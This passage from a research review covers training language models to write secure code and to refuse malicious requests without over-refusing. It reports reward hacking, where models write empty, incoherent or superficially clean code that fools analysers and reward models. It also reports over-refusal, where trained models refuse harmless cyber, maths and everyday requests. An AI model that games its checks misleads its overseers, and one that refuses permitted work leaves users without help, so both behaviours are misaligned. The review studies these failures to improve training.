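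GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs covering 431 types of weakness, with an explanation of each flaw and its fix. At first, 37.4% of the programs meant to be secure still had security issues. After GPT-4o revised them once using feedback from CodeQL and Bandit, this fell to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the code became overcomplicated and models trained on it did worse. Before the preference training, each model learned through supervised fine-tuning to explain the likely flaw and then write the secure program.

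The mask made a large difference. On SecurityEval, a collection of security-sensitive tasks, the two analysers found a problem in 55.6% of the original CodeLlama-7B's programs. Supervised fine-tuning on the new data reduced this to 31.1%. Adding SimPO without the mask gave 32.9%, while adding the localised version, which uses the mask, gave 15.6%. ProSec gained from SimPO without a mask, so a mask may matter less when the model has written both programs itself.

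SafeCoder did much worse in these tests than in those by He and colleagues, who had found its code secure more than 90% of the time. The SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B had a problem in 51.7% of its SecurityEval programs, barely fewer than the original model, and on another set of tasks it did worse than the original (69.2% against 47.8%). Much of the difference between the two studies is probably because Saqib and colleagues counted every weakness that either analyser reported, including types that SafeCoder's training had not covered, while He and colleagues looked for one expected weakness per task.

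Localised training also transferred better. Saqib and colleagues removed from the training data every weakness that appeared in two of the test sets, then retrained StarCoder2-7B. The retrained model had a problem in 16.6% of its SecurityEval programs, compared with 11.4% after training on all the data and 56.3% before training. The remaining data covered hundreds of related weaknesses, so the tested weaknesses were new to the model only in a narrow sense.

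The method can still make models worse at writing working code. When the researchers stopped training StarCoder2 to imitate the unchanged tokens, the insecure share of its code fell further, to 8.0%, but its score on ordinary Python problems dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%. They found that models trained this way could produce incoherent code or code that a computer can't parse, in which analysers find few flaws. This is reward hacking, although no reinforcement learning is involved. Even with the full method, Mistral-7B's score on those problems fell from 37.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 28.7%, close to its original score. The trained models sometimes wrapped simple operations in extra error handling, apparently for security.

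### Training on the reasoning and removing the instruction

SecPI targets pattern-based fallback by training a model to notice when a task calls for a security measure. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, designed it for reasoning models, and it works in three steps:

1. A language model goes through an existing collection of programming problems and selects those where a plausible solution could contain a weakness. This left 1,327 Python problems.
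2. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solves each problem under detailed security instructions. They tell it to list the weaknesses that might arise, draft working code, then check the draft against the list and revise it.
3. The target model learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and code from the problem alone, without the security instructions.

The target model is trained without the instructions that produced the reasoning, so it learns to reason about security whenever it gets a coding task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a function that greets a user by name on a web page. QwQ 32B at first inserted the name unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting. When told to write secure code, it only removed spaces from the ends of the name. After SecPI training, it identified the risk without being reminded about security and escaped the name so that a browser would treat it as plain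 text.

The tests used CWEval, where a program must both work and withstand attack to pass. The table also gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unrelated to security. "Prompt" means the original model given the teacher's security instructions.

| Model | CWEval: original | Prompt | SecPI | LiveCodeBench: original | Prompt | SecPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
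| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% | 53.2% | 52.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% | 52.0% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 53.8% | 54.7% | 55.3% |

All four models wrote secure, working code more often, by 9.3 points on average. This is stronger evidence than the results for the earlier methods, because deleting the risky part of a program would not have raised the score. On BaxBench, which tests whole back-end applications, the average gain was only 2.3 points, and QwQ, the best of the four, succeeded just 22.0% of the time. The models needed separate training on BaxBench's format before they could get measurable scores.

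Two of the models lost about seven points on ordinary problems after SecPI training. The training looks like a poor choice for QwQ, since the prompt gave nearly the same security without that loss, although training does spare users from having to know about the prompt or send it each time. The other three models gained more from the training than from the prompt, and two of them scored slightly higher on ordinary problems afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest that QwQ is more fragile because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, and that adding ordinary coding examples might reduce the loss.

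As expected, QwQ's reasoning on CWEval mentioned terms connected with the relevant weakness more often after training, rising from 14.5% of the time to 51.8%. Wang and colleagues also tried naming the correct weaknesses in the teacher's instructions. Those instructions worked best as a prompt, but the reasoning they produced was much worse for training. Because the teacher didn't work out which weaknesses applied, the student had no example of that step to learn from.

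To test whether the gain came only from a stronger teacher model's knowledge, the researchers trained QwQ on reasoning it had generated itself under the security instructions. Its CWEval score still rose by 8.6 points, compared with 14.0 when it was trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. So at least part of the gain came from getting QwQ to use abilities it already had.

If SecPI teaches a habit of checking, it should help with tasks unlike those in its training data. The training problems were all in Python, but the models also improved on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go, QwQ by 14.0 points and the others by 4.5 to 6.1. QwQ still gained 7.6 points when trained on realistic problems that the filter had judged irrelevant to security. It gained nothing from puzzle-like contest problems, perhaps because they gave it nothing realistic to reason about.

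Wang and colleagues also split the weaknesses into two groups, injection (where untrusted text becomes a command or part of a page) and memory safety. Training QwQ only on injection raised its memory safety score by about nine points, and training it on memory safety raised its injection score by about 25. The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the first gain as 9.9 points in one place and 8.9 in another. In its table, the percentage of all programs that both work and are secure is higher than the percentage of working programs that are secure, which is impossible. SafeCoder showed much weaker transfer, though on different models and tests.

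SecPI is also cheap. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100, about half of it for producing the reasoning.

### Fine-tuning against prompting, by language

Parameter-efficient tuning uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it changes only a small part of a model. The most common technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction made from two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. He et al. used LoRA for their 7-billion-parameter models and changed all the weights of the smaller ones. Both groups of models produced secure code about 90% of the time in their tests. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that replacing familiar insecure patterns doesn't require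 changing the whole network. Saqib et al. used LoRA throughout.

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting, which requires no training. They tested both on ten partly written web programs, each in four languages. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 separately for each language, and tried three kinds of prompt. The best prompt was *meta prompting*, in which the model writes its own instructions for secure coding and then follows them. The worst showed the model an insecure example and told it not to write such code, which increased the number of flawed programs for some models.

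The table shows their results averaged across the four fine-tuned models. "Severity" is the total of the severity scores for all the weaknesses found, mainly by CodeQL, and "flawed programs" is the number of programs with at least one weakness.

| Language | Fall in severity: meta prompting | Fine-tuning | Fall in flawed programs: meta prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 77% | 87% | 73% | 80% |
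| Go | 62% | 88% | 64% | 87% |
| JavaScript | 50% | 70% | 25% | 51% |
| Java | 48% | 75% | 20% | 41% |

Fine-tuning did better than the prompt in every language, but its lead in Python was small, and for GPT-4.1 the prompt reduced severity more in Python (88% against 83%). Both methods helped less in Java and JavaScript, where many programs passed user input along without checking it, a weakness that persisted under every approach. Database injection, which has a standard fix, disappeared after fine-tuning. Some repairs introduced new flaws, often in the code models had added to check input. In Java and JavaScript, severity fell much further than the number of flawed programs, so many programs still had a weakness, though a less serious one.

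However, the comparison gives fine-tuning a large advantage. Each model trained on 54 secure examples per language, which were completions of the same ten programs the researchers used for the test, so a model could do well by remembering the answers. Given how poorly SafeCoder transferred to new weaknesses, the result is weak evidence that fine-tuning would beat a good prompt on unfamiliar work. In the SecPI tests, which used new problems, fine-tuning beat a good prompt by 1.5 to 6 points.

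Many developers may be unable to fine-tune the model they use. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 but couldn't fine-tune it, because OpenAI didn't offer that option. Meta prompting reduced severity for GPT-5 by 65% on average. But prompts sometimes made the code fail functional tests. Another prompt, which listed security practices, lowered GPT-5's pass rate in Python from 96.3% to 83.3% on tests written by GPT-6 Sol.

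### What rival groups found

In two later comparisons, researchers re-ran SafeCoder and ProSec on newer models, and both groups found serious drawbacks. Each group was proposing its own method, so it had more reason to tune that method carefully than the older ones.

Wu and colleagues, who developed the reinforcement learning method SecCoderX, compared the methods by Effective Safety Rate, which measures how much of a model's code is both usable and secure. The original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 32.45%. SafeCoder lowered this to 20.15% and ProSec to 20.53%, both drops of more than a third. Across the models and earlier methods that Wu and colleagues tested, the rate typically fell by 14% to 54% of its starting value.

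*PurpCode*, which trains models both to write secure code and to refuse attack requests, reports different damage in Qwen2.5-14B. After SafeCoder training, the model answered only 26.3% of harmless cyber requests, down from 90.1%, which would make it of little use to a defender however secure its code. ProSec preserved the model's coding skill, but the share of attack requests that it handled safely fell from 99.1% to 82.5%.

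Neither SafeCoder nor ProSec is designed to change which requests a model accepts, so these changes are side effects. SafeCoder's may come from the ordinary conversations in its training mix. For general-purpose models, He and colleagues took these conversations from real exchanges with 2023 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably included refusals. If the re-run used a similar mix, the model could have learned the same caution. ProSec trains the model on thousands of requests about security-sensitive subjects and always rewards an answer in code, which may weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Nobody has tested either explanation.

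Studies seem to disagree about how ProSec affects coding skill. Its creators found a slight improvement and the *PurpCode* team found that the skill was preserved, while Wu and colleagues found far less usable code. Differences in what each group measured may explain part of the conflict. A model can keep its score on ordinary coding problems while getting worse at security-sensitive tasks, which ProSec changes most. A fix that removes a risky feature, or adds a check that rejects valid input, would lower the Effective Safety Rate without changing the score on ordinary problems.

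The training recipe could matter just as much. In ProSec's experiment, coding skill fell from about 45% to 15% when the training included too few ordinary-task pairs. A re-run with a slightly different balance, or with longer training, could therefore do serious damage that the original recipe avoids. ProSec is also designed to collect mistakes and repairs from the model it will train. If a rival group reused pairs written by another model, it would have lost that protection. The two groups also used different base models, one specialised for code and half the size of the other.

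The evidence against SafeCoder is stronger than the evidence against ProSec. Dai and colleagues, who had no competing training method to promote, also found that SafeCoder often made programs secure by deleting the risky code. The evidence that ProSec reduces usable code comes from one comparison by a competitor. An independent group could settle whether it does by rebuilding ProSec's pairs from a single base model, keeping the original balance of data, and testing security and function on the same programs.

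## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for vulnerable code

Fine-tuning on examples requires a supply of secure programs. Reinforcement learning removes that need, but its results are limited by how well the reward measures whether code is secure and works.

### One training step

SecCoderX, the method Wu and colleagues developed, uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. One training step works like this:

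1. The developer picks a task that is likely to induce a flaw, such as looking up a customer in a database by name. A careless program pastes the name straight into the database query, which lets an attacker type a command in place of a name.
2. The model writes several different answers to the same task. SecCoderX uses ten.
3. A scoring program gives each answer a reward, *r*.
4. GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how well the answer did compared with the others in its group:

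   Advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

5. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the full formula, which also contains two safeguards. One limits how much a single step can gain by changing a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself.

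Suppose the model gives four answers to the database task, and the reward is simply 1 if a checker finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the name to the database separately from the query | 1 | +1 |
| Pastes the name into the query | 0 | −1 |
| Pastes the name in after removing spaces | 0 | −1 |
| Contains an empty function | 1 | +1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If all four answers had earned the same reward, none would have had an advantage and the model would have learned nothing, so the best tasks are those where it makes the mistake only some of the time.

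The table also shows how a model can start *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't want. The empty function earns the same reward as the secure one, but it is much easier to write, and the model can use it for every task.

### Combining an analyser with unit tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, ran into this problem in early experiments. They rewarded a model only for code in which their static analyser found nothing wrong, and it learned to write empty programs or just comments. Their method, REAL, therefore adds unit tests to the reward:

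*r* = α × quality + (1 − α) × functionality

Quality is 1 if the analyser finds no flaws and 0 otherwise. Functionality is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and α sets the balance between the two. With α at 0.5, a program scores 0.5 if it is secure but passes no tests, or if it passes every test but has a flaw. It scores 1 only if it is secure and passes every test. Code that won't run scores −1.

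The team wrote its own analyser because CodeQL worked poorly on their tasks. It follows data through the program and warns if user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database call, without proper cleaning. They designed it to warn too often rather than too rarely. REAL trains with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward.

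The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two sets of tasks: SecCodePLT+, which covers 17 types of weakness, and SafeSQL, which covers database injection. "Clean" means the analyser found nothing.

| Training | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
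| Unit-test reward only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser reward only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| REAL (both rewards) | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

REAL does much better than either reward alone. The most worrying result came from using only the unit-test reward on SafeSQL, where the share of clean programs fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. Developers often use unit tests as the reward when training models to code better, and this result suggests that such training can teach models to write insecure code if nothing penalises it.

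Some of REAL's improvement probably has little to do with security. The training and test tasks came from the same collections, and supervised fine-tuning raised even a model with half a billion parameters from 12.8% to 87.2% on SecCodePLT+'s functional tests. A jump that large suggests the models were mainly learning the conventions the tests required. The scores in the clean column also have the same weakness as ProSec's tests, because the analyser that guided the training also graded the final programs.

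An analyser's penalty is also useless if the training tasks never lead the model to write vulnerable code. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on problems in the style of programming contests. Their reward weighted functionality at 0.6 and security, as measured by Bandit, at 0.4. To help a weak model get started, they gave partial credit for functionality: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the code ran, 0.6 if it printed anything, and more for each test passed.

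They then tested each version of the model on 20 problems. Bandit found no flaws in any of the programs, including those from the version with no reinforcement learning, so the evaluation doesn't show that the penalty helped. Contest problems mostly involve reading numbers and printing a result, which gives a program few chances to be insecure. Bandit also can't find flaws in code it can't parse, and only 15% to 60% of the programs were valid Python, depending on the version. The partial credit may have helped the best version, which wrote valid Python 60% of the time, up from 45% before reinforcement learning. But only one of its 20 programs passed any test, and two other versions got worse.

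### SecCoderX's tasks and reward model

REAL needs unit tests for every training task, and these take a lot of work to write. Wu and colleagues designed SecCoderX to work without them. They also avoided static analysers, which they considered too slow to score thousands of answers at each training step. Many analysers cover only some weaknesses or need a complete program that compiles.

The training tasks were based on public collections of real vulnerable code. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each piece of code and described five or ten projects in which something similar might appear. It then wrote a coding task for a project in one of five languages. Its instructions were to make the flaw likely without mentioning it or asking for unsafe code. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE weaknesses.

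One task began as a C function that read a directory name from a configuration setting. Its weakness was link following, where a program opens a link to somewhere else as if it were an ordinary file or folder. Gemini turned this into a task for a software build tool. The model had to write a Python function that creates a folder inside a workspace, rejects any path that leads outside, and puts a log file in the folder. A function that checks only the text of the path would miss a link inside the workspace that points outside it.

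Wu and colleagues then trained a separate model, based on Qwen3-8B, to judge the answers. They first trained it to imitate 37,000 analyses by GPT-4.1, each of which described a piece of code, listed the weaknesses it might have and examined them one by one. They then used GRPO to reward the model whenever its verdict matched the known answer. During SecCoderX training, this reward model also receives the name of the weakness that the task was meant to induce, so it can check for that weakness.

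The reward model is still often wrong. Averaged over four test sets, its precision was 59.4%, so about four in ten of the programs it flagged were safe. It caught 81.2% of the vulnerable ones. If half the programs in a sample were vulnerable, it would also flag about 56% of the safe ones at those rates. GPT-4.1 had almost the same precision (59.2%) and caught only 75.9% of the vulnerable programs, so a larger model would not necessarily have been more accurate.

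An unreliable reward model can still be useful because GRPO compares answers to the same task. If the reward model wrongly flags all ten answers, none of them gains much over the others, and scattered errors should partly cancel out over thousands of tasks. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because if the reward model always passes one kind of flawed code, training will teach the language model to write it.

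### How the reward blocks missing code

With no tests to run, SecCoderX compares each new answer with the one the model gave to the same task before training. The full reward is:

*r* = format + vulnerability + length + vulnerability × length × (1 + structural similarity)

- **Format** is 1 if the answer is inside a code block, and 0 otherwise.
- **Vulnerability** is 2 if the reward model judges the code secure, and 0 if not.
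- **Length** depends on the number of lines. It is 1 if the new code is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is outside that range.
- **Structural similarity** runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the original program's syntax, ignoring names, that reappears in the new one.

Three answers show how the terms combine. The last column gives the advantages if these three were the whole group:

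| Answer | Format | Vulnerability | Length | Product term | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 7.6 | +1.25 |
| Insecure but intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.05 |
| Empty code block | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4 | −3 | −1.20 |

If the reward had only the format and vulnerability terms, the secure program and the empty block would both have scored 3. The full reward strongly encourages the secure program, discourages the empty block, and is nearly neutral toward the insecure program.

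The product term matters most for code that is only partly missing. Suppose the model makes a program secure by deleting 40% of it, including the risky feature. Without the product, this would score 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5, which is higher than the 2 for leaving the program intact and insecure. The product lowers the score to between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the similarity, so deleting the code scores lower than leaving it intact. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, several earlier methods had appeared to improve security by deleting risky code.

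The formula has other gaps. A secure program of the right length would score 6 even if it had nothing in common with the original and did not do the job. A good repair can also score badly. If a secure version keeps all ten lines of the original function and adds six lines of checks, it is 60% longer, so its length score is −2. With a similarity of 1, its reward is 1 + 2 − 2 − 8 = −7, lower than the score for an empty block. Because SecCoderX never runs the code, a program that was broken before training gets full marks if it stays the same.

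### SecCoderX's results

The table shows how SecCoderX changed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Test | Version | Safety | Functionality | Effective Safety Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | Original | 61.53% | 54.33% | 31.98% |
| | SecCoderX | 69.40% | 56.53% | 37.32% |
| CWEval | Original | 33.61% | 60.17% | 32.91% |
| | SecCoderX | 38.66% | 56.09% | 34.31% |
| Average | Original | 47.57% | 57.25% | 32.45% |
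| | SecCoderX | 54.03% | 56.31% | 35.82% |

On average, safety rose by about 6.5 points and functionality fell by about one. The Effective Safety Rate rose by 3.37 percentage points from 32.45%, a relative gain that Wu and colleagues describe as roughly 10%. The other two models they trained had similar relative gains.

Most of the gain came from CyberSecEval's pattern search. On CWEval, which tests code by running attacks against it, the Effective Safety Rate rose by only 1.4 points, or fewer than two of the 119 tasks. The average therefore overstates the evidence that SecCoderX produces more code that is both usable and secure.

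An example from Wu and colleagues shows why a pattern search can overstate the improvement from training. The task was to write a C function that adds a slash to the end of some text. The original model reserved enough memory and then copied the text with the risky function `strcpy`. After training, the model measured the text once and copied exactly that many characters. Wu and colleagues call the first version vulnerable because the text might grow between the measurement and the copy. That could happen only if another part of the program changed the text at that moment, so in most programs both versions would be equally safe. The new version is better practice, but a checker that looks for `strcpy` would count the change as removing a serious flaw.

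SecCoderX preserved ordinary coding skill. The model's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, although the training included no ordinary coding examples. ProSec, one of the fine-tuning methods compared with it, was at a disadvantage on this model because Wu and colleagues used training pairs written by CodeLlama-7B. But ProSec also lowered CodeLlama-7B's Effective Safety Rate, from 20.0% to 11.6%, so the use of another model's pairs can't fully explain the decline.

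Using a larger model still worked better than this training. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, with no security training, had an Effective Safety Rate of 41.8%, and GPT-4.1 reached 55.0%.

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained the 7-billion-parameter model again. The table shows the change from the full method in percentage points:

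| Part removed | Safety | Functionality | Effective Safety Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
| Length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Structural similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
| Format | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

Without the vulnerability reward, nearly all the safety gain disappeared, so the reward model was useful despite its many false alarms. The length term was about as important. Wu and colleagues suggest that it helps the model find small repairs by keeping it close to its original program.

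The case for the similarity term is less clear. Removing it lowered functionality by 5.55 points, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it anchors the program's behaviour. Yet the Effective Safety Rate rose by 0.54 points without it, so the lost functionality came from insecure programs. Their part of the functionality score fell from 20.5 points to 14.4, while the part from secure programs rose slightly. That loss doesn't matter to someone who would never deploy insecure code, but a developer who would have found and fixed the flaw loses a working draft. The 0.54-point rise is too small to show whether the term is worth keeping, especially since removing the format term, which hardly matters for these models, had a similar effect.

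### Rewards for individual tokens

REAL and SecCoderX give one reward to a whole program, although its security may depend on a few tokens. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SRCode, a method intended to direct the reward to those tokens. SafeCoder's masks also pick out specific tokens, but they do so by comparing two versions of a program, while SRCode doesn't need a second version.

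A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, marks the tokens that make each program secure, such as those in a bounds check. Each marked token gets a bonus of 0.2. If the larger model also finds a vulnerability, SRCode spreads a penalty evenly over every token in the program, because many flaws are missing checks, which can't be traced to a single token. A separate reward model adds a score, and PPO then updates the model being trained.

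The balance between bonus and penalty could lead to reward hacking. The penalty depends on the number and severity of the flaws and is capped at 0.2. If that cap applies to the whole program, as the formula suggests, a vulnerable 200-token program with ten marked tokens would receive 2.0 in bonuses and lose at most 0.2. A model could then gain by adding more checks without removing the flaw. Quan and colleagues' results show no sign that this did serious harm, but they didn't test for it directly.

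SRCode starts with supervised fine-tuning on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, then uses reinforcement learning on writing secure code. The training data consists mostly of real C and C++ flaws that DeepSeek R1 repaired. In the table, the CWEval score is the share of C and C++ programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that both worked and were secure. The CyberSecEval score is the share that passed that benchmark's pattern search.

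| Training | CWEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary PPO only | 26.9% | 65.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary PPO | 30.8% | 66.8% |
| SRCode without supervised fine-tuning | 34.6% | 67.3% |
| Full SRCode | 38.5% | 74.8% |

Ordinary PPO lowered the CWEval score both times, while PPO with token rewards raised it. In one CWEval task, the program had to read a list index from user-supplied text and return −1 if the index was invalid. The code from the model trained with ordinary PPO checked the index but shut down the whole program when the check failed, so any user could crash it. The SRCode model's code returned −1 as instructed.

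SRCode's training focused on C and C++, but it also raised the share of secure, working Python programs from 45.0% to 54.2%. It did not reduce the model's score on ordinary coding problems. The C and C++ scores are all multiples of 1/52, so the test probably had 52 tasks, and the full gain amounts to about five of them. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, improved by only about one task. SRCode also depends on the larger model's knowledge of security, since it would reinforce any useless check that that model marked as secure.

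### Rising rewards and safer code

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by training the same model with each of three security rewards and testing the results by a method that none of the rewards used. The first reward was REAL's analyser. The second was *SecCodePRM* (2026), a trained model that judges code by reading it, as SecCoderX's does, but scores each step as well as the finished program. The third was their own system, FALCON, which runs the code and attacks it.

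In FALCON, a language model writes attack scripts in advance for each training task. The system runs them against the new program and looks for signs of damage, such as a planted secret appearing in the output. The program loses its security reward only if fixed rules detect an actual violation. Le and colleagues chose this cautious design because repeatedly punishing safe code would push the model towards defensive programs that don't work.

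They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO, giving equal weight to unit tests and security in every case. The table shows the share of new tasks from SecCodePLT+ on which the trained models' code passed both the functional tests and the security tests:

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
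| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward kept rising, but the smaller model's results on the new tasks eventually got worse when it trained with REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM alone. This looks like a subtler kind of reward hacking than writing empty code. The unit tests in the reward prevented empty code, but the model could still learn to write insecure code that scored well with the analyser or SecCodePRM. Training made 50 passes through the tasks, compared with five for SecCoderX, which gave the model more time to exploit errors in the scoring.

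Adding FALCON to either of the two judges that only read code helped, but combining those two judges didn't. This is probably because running an attack reveals different mistakes than reading the code does. The comparison somewhat favours FALCON because it tests code much as the final security tests do, although it never had access to them. Le and colleagues also didn't include SecCoderX's reward model, which might have done better than SecCodePRM.

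Yao and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about running code. When they replaced REAL's analyser with the security tests that came with their tasks, the share of SecCodePLT+ programs that were both clean and working fell from 61.6% to 31.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. But they used REAL's analyser to decide which programs were clean, which favoured the model trained with it. In both studies, the reward most like the final check did better, so which reward is better depends on which check better reflects real security. Le and colleagues' final check is probably the better guide, because it ran the code.

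Methods that involve no training can also reduce an analyser's warnings without making code more secure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested methods that use an analyser's findings to guide a model as it writes or revises code. On one set of tasks, most of them raised the share of working programs with no warnings by 12 to 48 points, but few significantly changed the share that passed both functional and security tests.

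*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, including its readability, speed and security, and found that models often game a single automated score. Kadam also tested 66 of the techniques on Gemma 4 31B against a simple alternative, which was to generate several programs and pick the best using an automatic ranking. Only one technique clearly beat this alternative on its main goal, about as many as chance would produce. The security techniques reduced analyser warnings much more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure.

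## Training models to refuse malicious requests and still answer legitimate ones

Penalizing a model for vulnerable code doesn't stop it from writing working malware for a user who asks, so developers also train models to refuse. They usually do this with supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. This reliably produces refusals, but the model often starts refusing harmless requests too, and later training for another purpose can undo the effect.

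### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusal

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful. "Can you help me" and "create a video" also appear in many innocent requests, but a model trained to refuse the whole request learns to associate every part of it with refusal. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts *refusal triggers*.

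To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. A request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then paraphrased each one three times, moving further from the original each time. The loosest version of the filing cabinet request is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

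The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests. The model was an "uncensored" version that refused almost nothing before this training. In the last column, ordinary requests with helpful answers had 80% of the weight in training.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
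| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loose paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful original, as the explanation predicts. The last column is the better evidence, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse nearly everything. Xue and colleagues also examined the internal activations of a Llama 2 model as it read everyday requests. The activations were closer to those of the triggers for requests it wrongly refused than for requests it answered.

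### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

Developers already try to prevent over-refusal by mixing in harmless requests. The training loss then has two parts, with α setting the balance:

Loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests)

The harmless requests often come from a general collection such as Alpaca, which has little in common with the harmful ones. A model can then do well on both sets by refusing anything that resembles the harmful requests in subject or style. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples made from the rewritten requests. The training data then contained pairs of requests that shared most of their wording but differed in intent, so the shared wording no longer predicted a refusal.

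The table shows the effect on the same Llama 3 model:

| Test | Before training | Alpaca examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

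The matched examples did far better than a general collection almost ninety times as large. Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces refusals below the original level, but all four refusal rates in this test are higher than before training. A model that refuses 59% of harmless requests because they sound harmful would still be a poor assistant for a security team.

The researchers suggest that the improvement on database questions was so large because words like "inject" and "drop" are risky in some contexts and routine in database work. That can't explain the equally large improvement on school maths. The model trained with Alpaca refused almost by default, so it was an easy baseline to beat. But in another test, the researchers made the harmless examples from the loose paraphrases, and the model refused 60.3% of everyday requests, about as many as with Alpaca. This is good evidence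 that the harmless examples need to stay close to the harmful ones.

The remedy also increases compliance with harmful requests, from 1.4% to 8.0% with supervised fine-tuning and from 8.2% to 25.3% when the researchers trained the same model with reinforcement learning. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", so vague, unhelpful answers counted as compliance.

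### PurpCode's rules and reasoning traces

In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2024–2025, five university teams attacked coding models that five other teams had trained to resist them. Amazon gave the defending teams a model with 8 billion parameters that it had deliberately trained weakly. An attacking team scored a point whenever it got a model to help with a cyberattack or write code with a known type of vulnerability, and the defending team scored a point whenever its model resisted. The models also had to remain useful for ordinary programming, so a team could not win with a model that refused everything.

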